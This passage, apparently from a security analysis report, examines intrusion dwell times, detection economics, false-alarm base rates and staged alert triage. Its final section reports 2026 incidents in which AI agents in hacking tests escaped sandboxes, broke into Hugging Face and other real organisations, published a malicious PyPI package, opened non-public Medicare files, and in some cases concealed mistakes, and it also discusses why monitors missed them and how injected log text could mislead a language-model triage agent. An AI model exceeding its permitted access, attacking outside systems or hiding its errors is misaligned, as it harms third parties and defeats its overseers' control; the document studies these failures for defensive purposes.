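| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

By these figures, two of the four well-known breaches were discovered fairly quickly for their time. The Equifax breach took 76 days to discover in 2017, when the median was 101, and the Target breach took 30 days in 2013, when the median was 229. The two spying campaigns, Storm-0558 and SolarWinds, went undetected for much longer than the medians for their years.

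Victims notice a smaller share of intrusions than they did in 2017, but when they do notice, they are about six times faster.

*Nowhere, man* (2026), by the security company Sophos, reports a much shorter median of three days. It covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. About 69% of the cases came from customers of Sophos' managed detection and response (MDR) service, where the median was two days. The rest came from its incident response teams, where the median was five days. A year earlier, the medians were one day for MDR and seven days for incident response, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*.

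The gap between two days and five may be partly due to how cases enter the data, not just to MDR. An MDR case usually starts when the monitoring team sees something, whereas many other firms call for help only once they know they are in trouble.

### Different intruders, very different delays

Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal data, then have to reveal themselves to demand payment. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time, noticed it themselves 41% of the time, and were warned by third parties 15% of the time. The median time from break-in to discovery was nine days. In espionage cases, where attackers have no reason to reveal themselves, it was 122 days.

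The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities and earn money for the regime. In several cases they went unnoticed for more than a year. They made up most of the insider cases Mandiant saw, and insiders accounted for 6% of intrusions whose starting point it could identify.

These workers are probably the closest comparison to a compromised AI model. Their employer creates their accounts and expects them to log in, read code and change systems, so there is no break-in to detect, and much of what they do is the job they were hired for. A developer likewise gives a model its access, and a compromised model could do useful work most of the time and use the same permissions to cause harm. That makes 122 days a better starting estimate than 14 for how long such a model might go unnoticed.

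The comparison has limits. Most of the workers wanted to keep drawing a salary, so they had reason to avoid doing anything alarming. The 122 days therefore mostly measure how long it takes to discover a false identity, rather than sabotage or theft. A developer can also record everything a model writes and test copies of the model, which no employer can do with staff. But if an insider can go unnoticed for months, the limits on their access have to protect the organisation in the meantime.

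The longest delays involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies have used against law firms, technology companies and others. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that intruders went unnoticed for a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians. The intruders chose machines that can't run EDR software, such as network appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines. In at least two cases, they copied an entire virtual server that held passwords or account data and read the files from the copy without switching it on, so any security software on the copy never ran.

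Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and even a year's logs would not cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Investigators often could not tell how the intruders had got in. A victim who doesn't know this can remove the backdoor but can't be sure of closing the original entry point, so late detection prevents less future loss.

### Why a falling median can mislead

The first problem is that the data leave out intrusions that haven't been found. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations searching for BRICKSTORM to find that the attackers had been inside for some time. Each such discovery adds a very long case to the data, so better detection can raise the median dwell time. The median can also stay low because organisations aren't looking.

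Attacks that the attackers themselves reveal, such as ransomware, have the opposite effect. Suppose investigators see 60 quiet thefts, each discovered after 100 days, and 40 ransomware attacks, each revealed on day five. The median time to discovery is 100 days. If the number of ransomware attacks doubles the next year and nothing else changes, the median falls to five days, although defenders are no better at detecting intrusions.

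This can't explain the whole decline since 2011, because the median for intrusions that victims noticed themselves, which excludes ransom notes, also fell, from 56 days in 2015 to nine in 2025. Detection has probably improved somewhat, but the intruders whom victims notice may also have become faster and noisier. The medians don't show how much each change contributed.

The rise from 11 to 14 days is equally weak evidence that detection got worse. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and North Korean workers, and espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before. The median for intrusions that victims noticed themselves fell slightly, and the share of all intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%.

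Both companies also see only their own clients. A firm whose staff remove an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the sample leaves out many of the quickest detections as well as the intrusions nobody has found. Changes in the client base can also shift the median. An earlier fall in Sophos's median, from four days to two, came from adding MDR cases to the sample, according to SecurityBrief UK.

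### How quickly intruders get what they want

The harm an intruder can do in a dwell time of 14 days depends on how quickly they work. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically took 3.4 hours after getting in to try to reach Active Directory, down from 11 hours the year before. Active Directory manages accounts and permissions on most Windows networks. When attackers stole data, they typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before anyone detected them.

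Slightly faster detection might have prevented some of the thefts, but that last figure doesn't show that it would have prevented most of them. The figure leaves out thefts that defenders stopped in advance, and copying large amounts of data may itself have set off the alarm. Attackers also launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, so a security team that works only business hours is absent for most of those attacks.

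Spies can move quickly too, even when they plan to stay long. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes a case in which intruders were using a web server on 11 April 2024, in a separate zone between the internet and the internal network. That day they copied the zone's account database, and the next day they reached the internal network and copied the account database there. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, about 510 days after the first recorded activity. The separate zone delayed them by roughly a day, which is of little use when detection takes more than a year.

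Criminal groups have also begun to divide the work. One group gets in, often by tricking somebody into installing a fake program, and hands access to another group that carries out the theft or extortion. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant.

The 22-second figure applies only to the 9% of investigations in which groups divided the work this way, and it doesn't measure how soon the second group does damage. In many cases, the first group's software automatically installs the second group's tools, and the second group may not use them until later. In one 2025 case, the second group's tool arrived about 70 minutes after the initial infection, and the group began using it about 45 minutes after that. Defenders had nearly two hours, enough time to disconnect one computer if somebody takes a minor malware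 alert seriously.

Another of Mandiant's clients was broken into twice in quick succession. A user installed a fake copy of a popular program, and a supplier passed the resulting access to a group that stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware. During the recovery, somebody installed another fake program, and the same supplier passed the access to a different group. This time the security team was on high alert and removed the intruders within two hours of the break-in. This is a single case, and few teams can stay that alert all year. Allowing only approved programs to run could have blocked both installations without anyone being alert.

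### A race between the intruder and the defender

A simple model puts the two times together. Let g be the average time an intruder needs to reach a goal, and t the average time defenders need to detect an intruder who is still inside. Suppose both times follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long the intrusion has already lasted. Detection then happens at a rate of 1/t and the intruder succeeds at a rate of 1/g. If the two are independent, the chance that detection comes first is detection's share of the combined rate:

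chance of detection first = (1/t) ÷ (1/t + 1/g) = g / (g + t)

If detection takes 14 days on average, an intruder who needs an average of two days is detected before finishing only 12.5% of the time. If restrictions slow the intruder to an average of 14 days, the chance of detection before the intruder finishes rises to 50%.

| Average time the intruder needs | Detection takes 14 days | Detection takes 1 day | Detection takes 1 hour |
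|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 hours | 1% | 12% | 77% |
| 2 days | 12.5% | 67% | 98% |
| 14 days | 50% | 93% | 99.7% |

In the model, recorded dwell time can also fall while the chance of catching intruders in time gets worse. If intruders reveal themselves when they finish, as ransomware gangs do, recorded dwell time ends at detection or success, whichever comes first, and averages g × t / (g + t). When g and t are both 14 days, the average is seven days and the chance of catching intruders in time is 50%. If intruders speed up so that g falls to two days, the average drops to 1.75 days, but the chance of catching them in time drops to 12.5%.

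For the same reason, a published median shouldn't be used directly as t. Even if every intruder stayed until discovered, a median of 14 days would imply an average of about 20 under an exponential distribution, so the chances in the 14-day column would be somewhat lower.

The exponential assumption matters less than differences between intruders. If every intruder needed exactly two days or exactly 14, defenders' chances of catching them in time would be 13% and 63%, instead of 12.5% and 50%. If half need one day on average and half need 27, the overall average is still 14 days, but defenders catch only 36% of intruders in time because they rarely catch the fast half.

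Mandiant's ransomware cases may reflect such a mixture of fast and slow attackers. In the simple model, the average dwell time is the same whether the attacker finishes first or the defender notices first. In Mandiant's data, the median was five days when the attacker announced the attack and 12 days when the victim noticed it, which would fit a pattern where fast attackers tended to finish and slow ones tended to get caught. But the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 54 ransomware cases, 24 announced by the attacker and 22 noticed by the victim, so the difference may be partly chance.

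Spying is also unlike a race because it has no single end point. A spy who reads email for a year takes something every week, and the North Korean workers collect a salary every month. If the loss builds up evenly, discovering the intruder halfway through prevents half of it. Late detection is therefore more useful against these intruders than against a gang that needs to succeed only once, provided the most valuable material wasn't taken on the first day.

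### Slowing intruders and blocking them automatically

In the worked example from the first section, 50 intrusions a year get past weak restriction, each would cost $200,000, and timely detection avoids 60% of the loss. If defenders detect 12.5% of intrusions in time, detection saves $750,000 a year but costs $1 million. If stronger restriction slows intruders enough to raise that share to 50%, the same detector saves $3 million. Stronger restriction will probably also keep some intruders out, but detection still pays for itself if at least 17 of the 50 get in.

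This is the clearest case for treating restriction and detection as complements, but slowing intruders helps most when detection takes days or a few weeks. If detection takes an hour, slowing the intruder from two days to 14 adds less than two percentage points to the chance of noticing the intrusion in time. The same delay raises that chance only from 0.5% to 3.4% if detection takes 393 days.

When an intruder needs only a few hours, detecting them faster is usually more realistic than slowing them down a hundredfold. People have to see an alert, understand it and decide what to do, which at night can easily take longer than 3.4 hours. Software that automatically blocks a program or disconnects a computer can act in seconds. But every false alarm then interrupts somebody's work, which is a common reason for switching the feature off. Target had switched off automatic deletion before its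 breach.

A compromise is to act automatically only where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one laptop, and to delay actions that can't be reversed. Delaying any deletion of backups by 24 hours would inconvenience few people and give defenders an extra day. Storage that prevents backups from being deleted or changed offers stronger protection. In one case Mandiant investigated, attackers deleted the settings that connected a company's systems to its backups, but the data survived because it was on this kind of storage. Recovery was slow and needed the supplier's help.

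Automatic blocking also works only on machines that can run the software, and the BRICKSTORM intruders deliberately chose machines that can't. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases. Yoder and colleagues recommend checking whether network appliances connect to the internet from their management addresses, which should generally contact only the manufacturer, for updates and crash reports. If so, an organisation would do better to block all other connections from those addresses than to look for them afterwards, because the block would apply from the first day, even if nobody found the intruder for another year.

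## Whether false alarms cancel the benefit

Defenders catch an intruder in time only if someone checks the right alarm quickly, but in many organisations nearly all alarms are false. If checking the false ones takes too much work, or staff get used to ignoring alarms, detection could be worthless.

### How a good detector ends up mostly wrong

Real intrusions that raise an alarm make up a share of all events equal to the base rate times the detection rate. For harmless events that raise an alarm, the share is one minus the base rate, times the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives precision by dividing the real alarms by all the alarms:

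precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small site with a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 records a day. The example has two attempted intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of alarms are real (0.000014 ÷ (0.000014 + 0.00001)). With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds very good, only 1.4% of alarms are real.

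The table treats every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 70% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

Even perfect detection barely helps in the bottom row, because there are only two intrusions a day to find among 100 false alarms.

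A detector with 1.4% precision can still be worth having. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alarm. At 15 minutes and an assumed $60 an hour, a check costs $15. In the worked example from the first section, catching an intruder in time saves $120,000, so checking breaks even if one alarm in 8,000 leads to a timely catch.

But two attempts a day is far more than the 50 intrusions a year that got past weak restriction in that example. At 50 a year, with the bottom-row detector catching 70% of intrusions, staff would check about 1,040 alarms for each real one. That would cost roughly $15,700 per real alarm, well below the $120,000 they could save. If stronger restriction cuts successful intrusions to five a year and harmless activity stays the same, they would check about 10,400 alarms for each real one, at a cost of $156,000, which is more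 than they could save. Good restriction can therefore make false alarms cancel the benefit of detection, because it makes real intrusions rarer.

These calculations assume that staff check the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and thought most people would lose faith in a detector well before half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, though Target's staff later ignored urgent alarms. Axelsson also repeated old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

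### What the alarms are about

The best-known figure on false alarms comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues found that it mostly referred to correct alarms about activity the organisation considered legitimate, which they call benign triggers. For example, a detector may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner knows about it and needs it for an old program.

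Other alarms are wrong. One SOC had a rule that looked for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers try to insert into websites. A customer sold a folding table with that name, and every sale set off the alarm. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off, because it also caught real attacks.

Better rules can remove wrong alarms, but recognising benign triggers requires someone who knows the organisation. Staff at one SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Outside monitoring teams often know even less about a customer's network, and some interviewees said analysts forward doubtful alarms to the customer as a precaution. An organisation that buys MDR may therefore still have to do much of the checking itself.

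A study of alarm logs gives firmer numbers. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed network alarms at a supercomputing centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. They sorted 14.4 million alarms from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
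| Unknown | 24% |

At least 27% of alarms are correct if failed attacks count, but only about 1 in 13,000 alarms identifies a successful attack. The lower figure is more relevant to what detection adds beyond least privilege and containment, because an attack they have already stopped usually needs no response.

The centre dealt with 45% of alarms by automatically blocking their sources. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take about 430 people working eight-hour shifts, so the team can't have investigated most of them individually. Even so, according to reports since 2002, it detected about two-thirds of successful attacks on the day they began. False alarms were also only part of the problem, because four of 11 successful attacks during the years covered by the alarm data could not be detected from network alarms at all.

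The 0.01% figure is less discouraging than it looks, or at least less informative. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password and used the server to attack other computers. This set off 1,101 alarms in about three and a half hours, before an analyst cut the server off. That one intrusion apparently accounts for nearly all of the 1,114 alarms in the top row. A typical computer there raised 0.14 alarms in four hours, so an analyst who looked at the number of alarms per computer, rather than at single alarms, would almost certainly have noticed the intrusion.

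Most organisations have far fewer alarms. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at about 100 a day and the largest organisations at nearly 1,000, though it also cites reports of more than 10,000. At 15 minutes each, 100 alarms take 25 hours of work a day, which a large firm can afford but a small one may not. It is less clear how many alarms are never examined. A 2022 survey reported by Security Magazine found that 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alarms open on a typical day, but staff may have examined some of those later.

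### What product tests measure

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs simulated attacks against detection products that their makers volunteer. For years a product could score well by raising an alarm about nearly everything. In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity to the test and began counting alarms. *CyberScoop*'s "Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors" quotes the head of the evaluations, William Booth, as saying that some products detected every attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%.

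A test with no false alarms is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless events it included. A product that raised no false alarms on 50 harmless events could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless events with no false alarms, and showing that it is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

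In the evaluation round that MITRE published in December 2025, some products grouped their findings into a few alarms per attack while others raised hundreds, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Three of the 11 products blocked harmless activity. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised full detection and no false positives. Unless the round included thousands of harmless events, that result is weak evidence of how many false alarms a customer would see in a year.

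MITRE gives vendors a day to reconfigure their products partway through the tests, which few attackers would allow. On the other hand, Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* notes that the tests leave out restricted user permissions and the tuning that customers do over months. The results therefore don't show how much a detector adds once least privilege is in place. Participation also fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 11 in 2025, according to Poireault (2026) in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. The new programme, from the British company SE Labs, will distinguish between products that only notice an attack and those that interrupt it before serious harm. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

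Product tests also leave out the staff who respond to alarms. CISA's red teams test products and staff together, and The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which only one SOC detected and contained the initial break-in. A SOC may have few false alarms because it gets few alarms of any kind.

### Searching for disloyal insiders

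Malicious insiders are probably the hardest case, because they are rare and most of what they do is their job. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the problem by describing a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 US government employees, ten of whom are spies.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
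| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting implicates about 200 loyal employees for every spy. The strict setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9%. The National Research Council assumed a more accurate test than the research supported, so the real results would probably be worse.

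Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can follow a positive result with a more accurate one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Suspected intrusions by outsiders are easier to check. FireEye's staff, for example, could confirm with an employee that they hadn't registered the second phone on their account, whereas asking a suspected spy is much less useful.

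An employer can reduce false alarms by screening fewer people. The US Energy Department cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If the employer in the example screened only the 2,000 employees with the most sensitive access, and all ten spies were among them, the sensitive setting would implicate 318 loyal employees instead of 1,598, and precision would rise to 2.5%. Least privilege helps here because it limits how many people can reach the secrets and therefore how many need screening.

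Security software has an advantage over a lie detector because it can observe thousands of actions by the same person, but it still has to distinguish an administrator's ordinary work from sabotage. In its 2025 evaluations, MITRE dropped a test in which an attacker altered the settings that determine which login systems a company trusts. According to Forrester, it did so because legitimate administration was hard to distinguish from malicious actions. If that is too hard in a staged attack, where the testers know which actions are hostile, it is unlikely to be easy in an office. If compromised AI models are rare, most alarms from monitors that look for them could likewise be false.

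### A cheap check followed by a careful one

The usual reply to the base-rate problem is to check alarms in stages. Ten days at Axelsson's site produce 1,000,000 events, 20 of them intrusions. Suppose a fast detector catches 70% of intrusions and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events. A slower check then examines only the flagged events. Among them, it confirms 90% of the intrusions and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless events.

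| | Intrusions | Harmless events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 20 | 999,980 | – |
| Flagged by the cheap detector | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Confirmed by the careful check | 12.6 | 10 | 56% |

Precision rises forty-fold, and staff handle about 23 cases instead of 1,014. But the two stages together miss 37% of intrusions. Most of these are the six that the first detector didn't flag, so they never reached the careful check. A more sensitive first detector that catches 90% of intrusions and flags 1% of harmless events would reduce the share missed to 19%. It would also send ten times as many events to the careful check, and final precision would fall to 14%.

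The careful check may be less accurate than this. If it correctly judged 80% of both the real and the harmless flagged events, it would wrongly confirm 200 harmless events instead of ten, and precision would be 5%. A second check also helps much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first, because a harmless event will probably look suspicious both times. It needs new information, such as what the account's owner says when called.

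*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting for more information makes sense against a spy who stays for months, but less sense against attackers who typically go for a network's accounts within 3.4 hours.

### Grouping and decoys

Grouping related alarms reduces work and need not discard any intrusions. The 1,101 alarms from the hacked database server could have been grouped into one case. But the software at the Illinois centre summarised a scan of 200 computers as a single alarm and left out their addresses. Yang and colleagues had to recover the addresses from connection logs, which the centre could keep for only two years. Grouping is safer if the original records remain available.

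Silencing alarms is riskier. Staff often add an exception to a detection rule so that it ignores a harmless program, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist. An intruder who looks like the exempted program then raises no alarm, perhaps years after everyone has forgotten why the exception was added.

A decoy is a file, password or server with no legitimate use. Honest users have no reason to touch it, so it avoids much of the base-rate problem. Suppose decoys at Axelsson's site catch only five of the 20 intrusions but set off one false alarm in ten days. Their precision would be 83%, compared with 1.4% for the cheap detector, but they would miss 15 intrusions. Decoys are therefore a good addition to other detectors but a poor replacement for them. An insider who knows where the decoys are can also avoid them.

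Legitimate software, such as backup programs and vulnerability scanners, can also touch decoys. The most persistent apparent attacker in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up but not documented.

### Language models as the first check

Language models can search logs and consider context before a person sees an alarm, so they could plausibly help filter out alarms set off by harmless activity. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an earlier system that learned from analysts' past decisions and automatically closed harmless alarms, reportedly missing few attacks. A system trained this way will also tend to copy the analysts' mistakes.

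*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,247 alarms from a recorded four-day simulated attack. The models had to decide what to search for and whether to dismiss each alarm or pass it to an analyst. Five standard designs missed 40% to 70% of the attack alarms. They often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

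Tsegai and colleagues' own design missed 3.1%. One model plans the search and reaches a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The design requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to forward it, because a dismissed alarm may never get another look. It forwarded 18.4% of alarms, and about 95% of those were real.

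The 95% precision would not carry over to a typical SOC, because 18% of the test alarms came from attacks. The design passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless alarms, or 1.2%. If only 1 alarm in 10,000 were real, roughly as at the Illinois centre, precision would drop to less than 1%. The centre's staff would still see far fewer alarms, about 160 a day instead of 13,800. At 15 minutes each, those 160 alarms would take 40 hours of work.

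The missed attacks are harder to predict. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from scans of websites for pages and weaknesses, and only two from an intruder gaining higher privileges. A model that recognises scanning may do worse on the quiet later steps that cause most of the damage. Attackers can also insert text into a log, for instance through a web request, and could use it to tell the model that the alarm is harmless.

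### Fewer alarms through restriction

Restrictions make intrusions rarer, which lowers the share of alarms that are real, but they can also make harmless activity more predictable. At the Illinois centre, researchers anywhere in the world could connect to parts of the network, so a connection from an unfamiliar country was weak evidence of an intrusion. On a network that accepts connections from only three offices, the same event would be worth checking.

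*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) describes a specification for rdist, a Unix program that copies files between computers. The specification lists the few things rdist may do with files, such as creating temporary ones. Anything else counts as an attack. If the list is right, false alarms should be rare. An organisation with such a list can usually enforce it as well, so that a forbidden action fails and the attempt raises an alarm. A refused attempt by a program with a narrow, stable job is much better evidence of an intrusion than a refused connection from the internet, which happens all day.

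If the stronger restriction that cut intrusions from 50 a year to five also cut false alarms tenfold, staff would again check about 1,040 alarms for each real one, and the yearly cost of checking would fall from about $550,000 to $55,000. Detecting 70% of the five intrusions in time would save $420,000. Leaving aside the price of the detector, false alarms would cancel that benefit if their number stayed the same, but not if it fell tenfold. How much a restriction reduces false alarms depends on its type. Patching a server keeps intruders out but leaves its normal activity as varied as before, whereas removing unused accounts, programs and connections also removes harmless events that could set off an alarm.

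## What the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories show

During 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had got into computer systems outside their assigned tasks. The most serious cases happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, the developer turns off the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks and relies on containment to keep the attacks inside the test environment. The incidents therefore provide a small set of cases for studying how containment fails and who notices.

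### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing AI agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that many sandboxes shared. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report says that they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

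On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the shared service to leave each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Unlike Target's staff, the responders investigated and understood a good part of what was happening, but the activity was probably easy to explain away because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

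On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. An alarm the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents until 20 July, when it was following up another alarm.

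That last alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

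All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises run with an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

In the first incident, a real company's website had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded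 that the target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security checks detected the malicious package and removed it in less than an hour. This was the only detection in the three cases that clearly limited the harm.

In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Even a perfect detector would have missed it without those transcripts.

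According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the seven runs in the four incidents. That left time to interrupt the runs, but no one was watching them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

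Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more often than not.

### A portal, a government test and some smaller cases

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

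OpenAI noticed the intrusion in mid-August, while searching old activity because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian and others, says that government staff read the email the next day, took four more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

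The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case on 4 August, in which there was no barrier between the model and the internet. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found 19 instances in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

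| Incident | Restriction that failed | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Isolation of the test network | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face within 5 days, OpenAI after 9 | Stolen credentials, private code and some internal data |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | A network connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, searching old records | Three to four months for the earliest | Intrusions at three organisations, and malware on 15 systems |
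| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | The same | Anthropic, gathering records for METR | About seven months | Intrusions into outside systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | None, since the tester allowed internet access | The institute | Reported on 4 August | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |
| Medicare portal, June | The portal's own limits on access | OpenAI, searching old records | About two months, then nearly four weeks to tell Australia | Non-public files opened |

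OpenAI has also disclosed milder cases. It paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes others going back to the previous October, including some in which models concealed mistakes or uploaded data to public websites without asking the user.

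Hugging Face was the only victim in the table known to have detected an intrusion itself. The Australian government and the two organisations Anthropic reached learned of theirs from the developer. The techniques were often simple. Anthropic says Claude exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login, so the victims could also have prevented some of the harm by securing their systems better.

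### One run in 23,500

Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If a detector flagged all six and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms, and only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Checking all 147 alarms would have taken about 37 hours at 15 minutes each. These transcripts are long, so two hours each may be more realistic, which comes to about seven weeks of work for one person. That workload would have been manageable, so false alarms are a poor explanation for why nobody noticed the incidents for months.

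False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that judges every action as it happens. Some of the bad runs went well past 1,000 actions. If each harmless action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of raising at least one. If all the runs were that long, the monitor would interrupt about 89,000 of them. To interrupt only 1 harmless run in 1,000, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million actions. Many tests are shorter, and errors within a run tend to cluster, so the real requirement is probably less strict. Still, a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for reviewing whole runs afterwards can be too high for live blocking to be useful.

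After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from internal security research, evaluations, training and other sources. It did this in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
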